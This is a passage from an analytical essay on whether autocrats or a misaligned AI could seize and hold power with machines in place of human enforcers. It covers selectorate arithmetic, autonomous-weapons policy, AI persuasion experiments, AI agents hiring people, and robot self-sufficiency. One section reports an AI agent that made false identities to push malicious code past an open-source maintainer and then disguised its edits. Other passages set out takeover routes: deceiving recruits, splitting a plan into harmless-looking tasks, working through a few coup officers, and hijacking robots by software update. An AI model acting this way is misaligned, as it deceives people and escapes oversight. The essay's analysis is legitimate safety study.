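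The proposed remedy is to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and to keep the best AI available to many parties. This is hard to combine with precautions against other dangers. Most people would want to restrict an AI that can help design a virus to a few users, but those users would then have a capability that nobody else had.

### Loyalty with forty insiders

The selectorate model can show how machine enforcers might change the price of loyalty. Suppose this time that the leader of the party state, with its selectorate of 100,000 and budget of $1 billion, needs 5,000 soldiers, policemen and officials. He then replaces all but 40 of them with machines. The 40 include the engineers who maintain the command system and a few advisers he cannot do without.

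A challenger could now promise $25 million to each member of a coalition of 40, but each current insider has only one chance in 2,500 of a place in it, so the promise is worth $10,000 to him. It was worth the same when there were 5,000 supporters, because the size of the coalition does not affect the price of one supporter. The leader's total cost falls from $50 million to $400,000 because he buys fewer people.

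This assumes that any party member could do an insider's job. If the job takes rare skills or access to the machines, the relevant selectorate might be only 400 people, which would change the answer completely.

| Regime | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | Expected gain from defecting | Leader's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human enforcers | 100,000 | 5,000 | $10,000 | $50 million |
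| Machine enforcers, insiders easy to replace | 100,000 | 40 | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Machine enforcers, insiders hard to replace | 400 | 40 | $2.5 million | $100 million |

With 400 candidates for 40 places, the leader pays twice as much in total as he did for 5,000 human supporters. With 800 candidates, he pays the same total as he did for the 5,000. According to *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (2020), supporters fear exclusion more when the selectorate is larger. A ruler with machine enforcers would therefore want many people who could run the machines, or machines that could run one another.

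Everyone else would do worse in either case. If a road is worth one unit to each citizen, as in the University of Chicago model, a ruler with 5,000 supporters has a reason to build it if it costs less than 5,000 units. With 40 supporters, he would build it only if it cost less than 40 units, even if a million citizens would benefit.

Machine followers would make a plan to seize power easier to keep secret, because fewer people would need to know of it. Suppose each person who knows has a one in a thousand chance of giving the plan away. If 5,000 people know, the chance that it stays secret is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. If 40 people know, it is about 96%. Real leaks are not independent, since one arrest can lead to others, but a small group is still much safer. Officials who might have warned the public would not know of the plan.

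The risk of betrayal is harder to judge. One disloyal guard among 5,000 can do little alone, but one of the 40 might hand the whole army to a rival. Forty people who see each other every day can also plot more easily than 5,000 strangers, though a ruler could watch them much more closely. Machine soldiers would protect a ruler from crowds, and from an army that stopped obeying as Ceauşescu's did, but not from the person who could change their orders.

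A ruler who relied on machines would also face a new kind of rival. In the theory as Harvard Growth Lab presents it, a challenger, whether a revolutionary or a coup plotter, has to win over the leader's supporters. Someone who broke into the machines' command system would not have to win over any of them.

These figures all depend on concepts that may not fit such a regime. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful ideas in autocracies that have no working formal rules for replacing a leader. A ruler with a private army of machines would probably have no such rules, and nobody could say who belonged to his selectorate. The example gives better support to the claim that replaceable insiders are cheap than to any estimate of how much a real ruler would save.

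### The dispute over weapons that cannot refuse

In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department had a dispute over whether AI should be able to kill without a person's involvement. In January, Amodei had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people are often unwilling to go beyond a certain point, but an autocrat with AI would not face that limit. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said that constitutional protections depend partly on soldiers who would disobey illegal orders.

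The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that present AI was too unreliable for them and, without proper oversight, could not be trusted to show the judgement of professional soldiers.

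The department answered that it did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The department's standing policy on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

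Since neither side said it wanted fully autonomous weapons immediately, they disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. The department had a good argument that an elected government should set them. A company that could veto military action would itself be a small, unelected group with power over the armed forces. Anthropic's position is stronger on the word "lawful". The government that gives an order usually also decides, at least at first, whether it is legal, and a soldier's refusal matters most when that decision is wrong.

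Autonomous weapons that cannot refuse orders would make the most difference in a coup or an uprising at home. Soldiers seem more likely to refuse when the crowd in front of them could include their own relatives, which is also when a ruler's survival may depend on them. The policemen at Józefów had permission to refuse and most of them killed anyway, so human judgement did almost nothing to protect the victims of that massacre. It did much more to protect the Romanians who rose against Ceauşescu.

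Engineers could in principle build weapons that rejected unlawful orders more reliably than those policemen did. But whoever controls a weapon's software can rewrite its rules, and a commander has no such power over a soldier's conscience.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Rulers might come to depend less on people even if nobody plotted anything. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. People influence governments openly, for instance by voting, but also because governments need their work. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever done without their work.

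States have needed citizens to pay taxes, run the economy and fight. An educated workforce and a willing army made the state stronger, so states had a reason to educate people and often to give them political rights. Kulveit and his colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. By contrast, governments that live on oil revenue need their people's taxes less and can buy the support of the army and the elite.

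AI could weaken this connection in several ways at once. Companies run by AI might pay most of the taxes. Automated police could predict protests and stop them before they began. AI might draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens could challenge them only with AI's help. People might still vote, and might be richer and safer than before, but the politicians they elected would ask AI what laws to pass and what the existing ones meant. In the worst case, the state would treat people as a nuisance. La Boétie's advice to stop serving the tyrant would not help them, because nobody would want their service anyway.

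Kulveit and his colleagues think competition would make it hard for voters to stop this process even if they noticed it, because a country that kept people in these jobs could fall behind one that didn't. Companies that profited from AI would also have more money to influence politics and public opinion. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

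The comparison with oil states is the best evidence offered for this view, but it is mixed. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it already was one when the money arrived, so institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needed nurses, teachers and soldiers, so it cannot show what would happen to a state that needed nobody.

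Ukrainian peasants starved under Stalin even though the state needed their labor. A ruler whose state ran on machines would lack even that reason to keep people alive.

### Whether machine followers would make a ruler safer

All of this assumes that rulers would gain from replacing people. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people by threatening them with trial and prison, but they cannot meaningfully try or imprison an AI agent, which can also copy itself or move to another country. They also cannot inspire it, because Veitch thinks an AI would only imitate devotion to the nation or the party and would not be loyal in the human sense.

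He adds an economic reason. Dictators often justify their rule by delivering growth. If AI produced that growth while making human labour worth less, they would have many redundant and resentful citizens, along with machines they could not discipline.

The argument about punishment is weaker than it looks. Rulers threaten and reward people because people have aims of their own. A rifle has no aims, so a ruler doesn't need to secure its loyalty. If an AI reliably followed his orders, he would not need to frighten it, and a rival could not bribe it or threaten its family. In terms of the selectorate model, he would not have to pay for its loyalty. Imitated loyalty would also be enough for most of his purposes, since a drone that fired on a crowd would kill people whether or not it felt loyal to him. If it failed to fire, he could retrain it or replace it with an earlier copy, which he could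 not do with a human guard.

Veitch's argument is much stronger if the AI has aims of its own, or if somebody else can change them. An AI might pretend to be loyal until it no longer had to. A ruler might also buy his machines from a foreign company that could still alter them, or fail to find a loyalty that an engineer had hidden in them. Human guards usually desert a few at a time, which gives the ruler some warning, but machines that shared a flaw could all turn on him at once.

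He would also find it hard to protect himself against this. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* observed that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. The attempt would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. The same reader pointed out that if an AI took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed him the power, that would be good evidence that it was doing as he wished. Rulers who survived the attempt would thus tend to be the ones whose machines obeyed them.

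Redundant citizens would be most dangerous to a ruler early on, while he still needed human police to control them. After that he might buy them off, as oil states do, or rely on machines to suppress them. Veitch is therefore probably right only about a ruler who automates his state before he can trust the AI.

A ruler's insecurity would not necessarily help his subjects either. When insiders overthrow a dictator, the new dictator still needs people to serve him. If an AI overthrew a dictator who had already replaced his soldiers and officials with machines, it would take over a state that could run without human soldiers or officials.

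## Whether an AI could get people to act for it

A dictator who had replaced his soldiers and officials with machines would already control a state, but a misaligned AI acting for itself would start with no money, staff or legal standing. It would need help from people who had them. Its chances of getting that help would depend on what those people had to do and how much they had to know.

### Four kinds of accomplice

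A person might help a hostile AI out of belief, for pay, under threat, or because the AI had deceived him.

| Accomplice | What the AI would need | What would be likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | A cause or personal bond that survives doubt and danger | People who hear the appeal and reject it, and believers who change their minds |
| Paid | Money, a way to send it and a way to check the work | Bank records, identity checks and workers who compare notes |
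| Coerced | A hold over the person and a threat he believes | The victim, who has good reason to go to the police |
| Deceived | A false identity, or a job that looks harmless | Anyone who checks the story |

Helpers who believe in the AI's cause are the most valuable, because they will take risks and keep working when nobody is watching or paying them. They are also the hardest to recruit in secret, since the AI would have to approach many people who would refuse, and some of them would report it.

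Coercion is probably the least useful method for an AI with no forces of its own. It could threaten only what it could do from a computer, such as publishing someone's secrets or emptying his bank account. Such threats might get a password from an employee, but they are a poor way to keep him working for the AI for years, because each new demand gives him another reason to confess.

The four kinds overlap. Someone who joined a political movement without knowing that an AI ran it would be a believer, but the AI would also have deceived him about whom he was working for.

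### Debaters, fundraisers and a one-pound bonus

The best evidence on how well AI can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers were at Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In their four experiments, 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

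The human experts had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, and each had about eight hours of paid research time. Later, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

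| Human persuaders | Number | Gain in agreement over the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

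Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The AI therefore seems to have won by supplying more material. The results contain no evidence that it had found a hidden weakness in human psychology, as some people fear a superintelligence would.

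Speed is still an advantage, and running many copies would multiply it. A company running 30,000 copies, each holding one conversation at a time, could hold about three million 14-minute conversations a day. The typical canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. But the participants were paid volunteers, and most people would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about policy.

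The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

Giving away 21 pence of a bonus is a very small sacrifice. A recruit to an armed movement has to risk prison or death for months, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a chat could persuade many people to do that. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might keep people persuaded,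 but nobody has tested that.

However, a movement needs to win over only the few people who are easiest to recruit, and averages are little guide to how they would respond. If an AI talked to 100 million people and one in 10,000 became willing to commit crimes for it, it would have 10,000 recruits. But if one in 1,000 reported the conversation, the authorities would receive 100,000 reports. The AI could reduce the risk of being reported by starting with innocent conversations and revealing its purpose only to people who seemed receptive. Human extremist groups recruit in much the same way, but police still infiltrate them.

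Small changes of opinion might matter more in elections. A shift of two percentage points could decide a close election, and the winner would gain control of an existing army and police force. But the winner would be human, so the AI would still have to control that person through belief, money, threats or deception.

People become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew a model called GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. In a much more serious case, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about his plan, and it had encouraged him. But the plan was his own, and he acted alone. The protests over GPT-4o are better evidence about ordinary users. They suggest that some people would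 object to shutting down an AI they were fond of, which could help it survive, but they don't show that people would fight for it.

### Machines that hire people

Paid accomplices do not have to care about the AI. In early 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes jobs including collecting a package from a post office and, for $100, holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it.

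Workers signed up much faster than jobs appeared. Soon after the launch, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active AI agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 active listings on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 workers, nearly 1,800 per listing. The site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, has since claimed more than 787,000 profiles.

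These figures suggest that many people have no objection in principle to working for an AI, but they are weak evidence that those people would do anything important for one, since filling in a profile involves no commitment. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* notes that some jobs drew several applicants but were reportedly never completed, and that people, rather than AIs, still seemed to be setting up or testing many of the tasks.

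An employer that cannot visit the site also has to check that workers did the job. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and recorded which of 11 kinds of evidence each one required from workers. The audit covered only these requirements, so it cannot show whether workers met them honestly. An AI with many copies could easily check a lot of evidence, but if it relied on photographs and documents, workers could fake them.

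It would also need money. Some writers point to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made a fortune by publishing a design online. His case shows that someone can become very rich anonymously. But he appears to have left nearly all of that fortune untouched, so his case doesn't show that he could have spent it on factories and staff without being identified.

A longer experiment began in San Francisco in April 2026, when the startup Andon Labs told an AI agent called Luna to open a shop for less than $100,000. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock and decor, advertised for staff, interviewed candidates and hired two people. Luna did not tell them at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI, and according to The News International's *Study reveals AI retail agent runs $100k shop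 in San Francisco*, some candidates did not realize they were talking to one. One of the two people hired asked whether he would ever speak to a human during the hiring process, and took the job after Luna said no.

Luna was not a very capable manager. It forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. A superintelligence would not make such mistakes, but it might still need what Andon Labs provided. The company signed the lease, helped with permits and was the workers' legal employer. The shop shows that people will take instructions from an AI when a human company guarantees their wages, though Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just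 Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in it except as marketing for Andon Labs. An AI without such a sponsor would have to find or invent one.

### The maintainer who said no

Luna had permission to hire people, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried to get help from people it had no permission to contact. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which researchers ran seven AI models on a cybersecurity problem a total of 122 times. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Seventeen of these involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of an OpenAI model.

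In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

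Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it seems to have done so because deception looked like a way to solve the problem. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and given them open access to the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to succeed. The investigators could not tell how far it understood that the people were real. They found no evidence of resulting harm.

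The agent's plan to use people failed because one person checked. A maintainer who refuses a change can stop it completely, whereas one policeman's refusal at Józefów changed nothing because others would shoot in his place. Organizations that require someone to approve important actions are therefore better protected against a deceptive AI than the size of their staff would suggest.

This protection is weaker against an AI that can try many times. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, since maintainers who catch one warn others, but the AI would also learn from its failures. In this case the AI was active for about three days before AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. They then contained it within about an hour. AISI judged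 that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

### Small jobs and large ones

The maintainer could refuse because he or she could see the malicious code, but a contractor who sees only a harmless part of a plan has no reason to refuse. Someone who collects a package does not know what is in it, and a machine shop that makes a metal part may never learn what the part is for. An AI could divide the work much further than the Germans did when they cleared the Polish ghettos.

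Human conspirators cannot hide the full plan from everyone involved, because somebody has to know how the parts fit together. A large project requires many managers, any of whom might reveal what they know. Copies of an AI could manage the work instead, so that no human would see the full plan.

The closest historical example is probably the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. More than 100,000 people worked on it, and most did not know what they were making until the United States bombed Hiroshima. So thousands of people can help build a terrible weapon without knowing it. But the project belonged to a government at war, which could buy whole towns, tell workers not to ask questions and rely on the police. An AI working in secret would have none of these advantages, and Lee's doubts about factories and building permits would fully apply to it.

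The risk of exposure also grows with the number of workers. Suppose each worker has a one in a thousand chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. With 500 workers, there is about a 61% chance that nobody does. With 500,000, roughly the number of people who took part in the Holocaust, the AI should expect about 500 reports. An unwitting worker might report only one odd task, so a few reports would do little damage, but investigators who received hundreds could begin to connect them. Hitler did not have this problem inside Germany, because the police who would have received such reports worked for him.

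An AI also cannot make some work look harmless, however finely it divides the tasks. Soldiers know when they are seizing a television station, and guards know when they are holding prisoners. A common military rule of thumb is that controlling a population where people are resisting takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For the whole world, that would be about 160 million. Ordinary governments manage with far fewer because most people obey them, but an AI that people recognized as a conqueror could not count on obedience.

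This is the sceptics' best point about recruitment, but it applies more to ruling people than to killing them. An AI would not need to hold territory to release a plague, and in Yudkowsky's laboratory scenario it has to deceive only one assistant.

Soldiers may understand what they are doing without knowing that they are doing it for an AI. They might take orders from a party leader who secretly relied on an AI, or from a foreign government that existed only in messages. They could still refuse to shoot for the reasons soldiers have always had, but not because the orders came from an AI. An AI that needed an army would therefore do best to hide behind a human cause, and its chances would depend on the conditions that help human movements win.

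### Hitler's speeches as a lower bound

Some writers think Hitler shows how much someone can achieve through persuasion. He used his skill as a speaker and his understanding of people's prejudices to take over much of a continent. A superintelligence would be better at persuasion than any human, so these writers argue that we should expect it to achieve at least as much.

Hitler's election results suggest that his skill as a speaker doesn't explain his rise by itself. The Nazi Party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, when he was already an experienced speaker, 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. The biggest change after 1928 was the Depression, which left about six million Germans unemployed by early 1932. He also had a national party with its own newspapers and several hundred thousand stormtroopers, and he spoke to people who already shared his anger at Germany's defeat in 1918.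 He still never won a majority in a free election. Conservative politicians who thought they could control him persuaded President Hindenburg to make him chancellor.

Hitler is also an extreme case. Many agitators competed for followers in Germany in the 1920s, and people remember the one who won. His career sets a lower bound on what a superhuman persuader could achieve only if that persuader also had Hitler's party, audience and luck.

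An AI might make up for the absence of some of these conditions. Copies of it could do the work of a party's organizers and tell every listener something different. An AI that did not age could wait decades for a depression. The shared nationalism would be harder to replace. Hitler presented himself as an ordinary German soldier who had suffered with his country, but an AI could not honestly claim to be one of the people it was addressing. It would need a false identity or a human spokesman, who might then decide that he no longer needed the AI.

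A thought experiment about ancient Rome raises the same difficulty. Some people doubt that a hundred modern scientists and strategists sent back in time could conquer the empire, because even with machine guns they would soon run out of ammunition. The usual reply is to send different people. Doctors could win gratitude with cures, preachers could start a religion compatible with the old ones, and diplomats could bribe Rome's allies until the Romans joined the newcomers voluntarily.

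An AI could do something similar by being useful. People it had cured or made rich might sincerely defend it, and it would not have to lie to them about what it had done. This seems a more plausible way to gain millions of supporters than making speeches. But it is slow, and these supporters would have a reason to stop if the AI turned against them, so it would have to keep them satisfied until it no longer needed their support.

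### The Chilean coup

A coup would need far fewer people than a mass movement. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the overthrow of Chile's president, Salvador Allende, on 11 September 1973. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%, but he could do little once the armed forces turned against him. The coup ended 46 years of democratic rule and began 17 years of dictatorship. Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the entire coup, but thinks an AI might one day organize something similar remotely.

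During the 1973 coup in Chile, General Augusto Pinochet directed much of the operation by radio from a communications post on the edge of Santiago, so most of the troops never saw him that day. The plotters needed to persuade only the commanders, because the soldiers followed their usual chain of command. An AI that won over a handful of commanders, or imitated their voices well enough, might get the same result without a mass following.

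But Pinochet already headed the army. Allende had appointed him less than three weeks earlier, believing him loyal. His fellow commanders knew him, had agreed to the plan beforehand and expected to govern afterwards. An AI would have to find officers with their own reasons for a coup, and if the coup succeeded, those officers would command the army. To stay in control, the AI would have to keep deceiving them or make itself indispensable.

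An AI that imitated commanders would avoid that difficulty only briefly. Its forged orders might put troops on the streets for a few hours, until the real generals contradicted them. Pinochet's government lasted 17 years because officers kept obeying him long after they could have checked who was giving the orders.

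## Whether machines could replace human hands

An AI that took power through a few officers, as in the imagined version of the Chilean coup, would depend on them until machines could do their work. How long that would take depends on how much work the machines would have to do, and people who argue about it often assume very different amounts.

### Taking control and surviving alone

An AI with enough physical force to seize control while people kept the economy running would have crossed what could be called the takeover threshold. It would cross what Cotra calls the self-sufficiency threshold when it could keep itself going after people had stopped working or died.

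An AI would need much less capability to take over than to replace human workers, because a conqueror does not have to know how to run a power station. When Germany occupied France in 1940, most French railwaymen, policemen and engineers stayed at their posts. By August 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working inside Germany, most of them under compulsion. An AI with enough weapons could make people work for it in the same way.

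An AI that could seize power but could not yet sustain itself would still need living workers, as a tyrant does. The workers could cut off its electricity, but they would suffer badly too, because the same power stations supply hospitals and water pumps. Once the AI could sustain itself without them, a strike would achieve nothing.

Much of the dispute about robots comes from confusing the threshold for takeover with the threshold for self-sufficiency. Lee's argument that robots would need other robots to repair them concerns self-sufficiency. Karnofsky's AIs, which have a defended headquarters and some human allies, would only need to reach the takeover threshold. Evidence that no robot can repair a power line is therefore a weak answer to Karnofsky. Similarly, a convincing account of a robot army would not show that an AI could do without human electricians.

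### What a data centre needs

Most copies of an AI would run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, most data centres would probably lose power within days. Grid operators have to keep electricity supply equal to demand at every moment, and many power stations burn fuel that people deliver. Data centres have backup diesel generators, but usually store only enough fuel to run them for one to three days.

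The table follows the chain from the electricity supply back to the factories that make chips. The times are rough estimates, and each applies only if everything above it in the table still works.

| What the data centre needs | What machines already do | What people still do | When trouble would start without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Adjust the output of power stations | Run control rooms, supply fuel, repair lines and transformers | Hours to days |
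| Cooling | Pump water and blow air | Treat the water, clean filters, replace pumps | Weeks to months |
| Spare parts | Detect faults and move work to other computers | Remove failed parts and fit new ones | Months to years |
| New chips | Carry silicon wafers around the plant and process them | Maintain the equipment and supply chemicals | Years |
| Chip-making equipment | Cut and polish many of the parts | Assemble, align, ship and install it | Years |

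In most of these jobs, machines do the routine work and people do the repairs. Chip plants are among the most automated factories, but they still employ thousands of technicians because equipment breaks in ways its designers did not foresee.

A shortage of spare parts would weaken an AI slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it reported that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year and half in a little over seven years. Many such faults are temporary, so the real losses were smaller. An AI could also stockpile spare chips or run fewer copies, which might give it years to build its own supply.

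Replacing the chips would be the hardest part. The most advanced ones come mainly from one company in Taiwan, TSMC, which prints their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines for this. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from thousands of suppliers. An AI could use older kinds of chips, which many more plants can make, but it would then run more slowly or use more electricity.

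The AI would not have to reproduce the whole human economy. About a quarter of the world's workers are in farming, and machines would not need food, schools or hospitals. Nobody knows how small an industrial system could be and still make all its own parts, which is a major reason estimates of when AI might become self-sufficient differ so much.

### Robots in 2026

Many robots already exist, but few could do repairs. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025 to five million, more than double that of seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

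People still greatly outnumber robots in manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) gives a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 people. A typical industrial robot is an arm, bolted to the floor, that repeats programmed movements. A robot that welds car doors can't go outside to find out why the power has failed.

Humanoid robots are the most obvious candidates for that kind of work because people built power stations and server rooms for human bodies. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 16,000 humanoids were made that year. Differences in definition probably explain part of the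 gap, since the federation counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres and excludes consumer and military models.

Most of these machines do very little useful work. The federation found that most current uses are specialized and often need a person to control the robot from a distance. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to improve their AI models. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) also reports that carmakers were trying out fewer than 100 of the robots per plant.

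One of the longest trials took place at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Figure, which makes the robots, said in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts there over about eleven months. This was real factory work, but the robots repeated one job in a place that engineers had prepared for it. A technician sent to a failed cooling pump may have to find the fault, free a rusted bolt and improvise a replacement part. No robot on sale can do that reliably without help.

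This could change quickly, because better software can make existing hardware more useful. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has got robots with simple grippers to do high-precision tasks. Sales figures for 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what robots will be able to do in 2030, but they show that an AI trying to become self-sufficient today would have almost no suitable robots to use.

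### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Machines that fight have advanced much further than machines that repair. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides have come to rely on FPV ("first-person view") drones, which pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. Denain and Rivière report that production began in small workshops and grew to more than two million drones a year. By 2025, Ukrainian commanders attributed most Russian casualties to drones.

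Most of the drones still had human pilots. Jamming often cuts the radio link during the last part of a flight, so some manufacturers have added software that can follow a target the pilot has chosen and finish the attack alone. Others have attached a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control throughout.

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid drones in lorries, had them driven deep into Russia and used them to attack bombers at several airfields. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones took part, each with its own operator. The lorry drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. An AI might recruit unwitting drivers in the same way and fly the drones itself. But the operation took a state more than a year and a half to prepare, and it did not capture any territory.

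Ground robots mostly carry supplies to the front, bring back wounded soldiers and lay mines, though some have machine guns. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots, with no human attacker in sight. That is close to what Arendt imagined robot soldiers might make possible. But people drove the machines remotely, and other people had built, charged and armed them. Ukraine still needed infantry along most of the front.

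If software replaced the pilots and drivers, such a force would depend on far fewer people who could refuse to attack, though it would still need mechanics. The evidence from Ukraine suggests that machines could help an AI cross the takeover threshold long before they made it self-sufficient.

An AI might not have to build this force secretly, which was the difficulty Lee raised with his imaginary weapons factories, because companies and armies are buying robots for their own reasons. In a paper on how robotics and advanced AI may combine, RAND, an American research organization, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also says that existing safety practices for machines connected to computers could reduce the risk if people applied them properly. An obvious precaution would be to prevent any single update from reaching every robot at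 once.

### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND also studied the much harder task of killing everyone in its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

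They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to or how likely it was to try. They did not count the collapse of civilization as success. This standard is demanding because Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

The team examined three dangers that people already regard as possible causes of extinction.

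| Danger | The team's conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched every warhead | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Engineered pandemics | A plausible extinction threat | Isolated communities would be the main obstacle |
| Changes to the climate | Not through ordinary warming, but possible through industrial production of much stronger greenhouse gases | People could adapt to ordinary warming, perhaps by moving towards the poles |

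Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not impossible, and that it could not happen by accident. An AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any one of them:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the danger, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
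4. It would have to keep operating without people to support it, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

The fourth requirement addresses a possible objection to the self-sufficiency threshold. An AI whose only aim was to kill everyone might not mind destroying itself, so its dependence on electricians would not deter it. But if the team is right, that dependence could still make it fail, because its computers might stop before it had reached the last survivors. The AI would need to keep running only until everyone was dead, which is much easier than maintaining itself for centuries.

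In its reply to the study, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND considered the wrong order of events. An AI would take control first. It could then force some people to kill others or trick them into making weapons, and it would not need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

This is a good criticism of the third requirement, because an AI that already ruled would no longer need to hide. Ruling would also make the fourth easier to meet, since the AI could have people build the machines that would replace them. But the reply assumes that an AI could gain and keep control, which is the main question in dispute. The RAND study is better evidence about how hard a sudden attack would be for an AI that depended on people than about what an established AI ruler could do.

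The study is also limited because three people examined three known dangers. A superintelligence might find a fourth, which no such study could rule out. The study is still a useful correction to the common assumption that an AI with access to nuclear weapons could wipe out humanity at will.

### From a million robots to a billion

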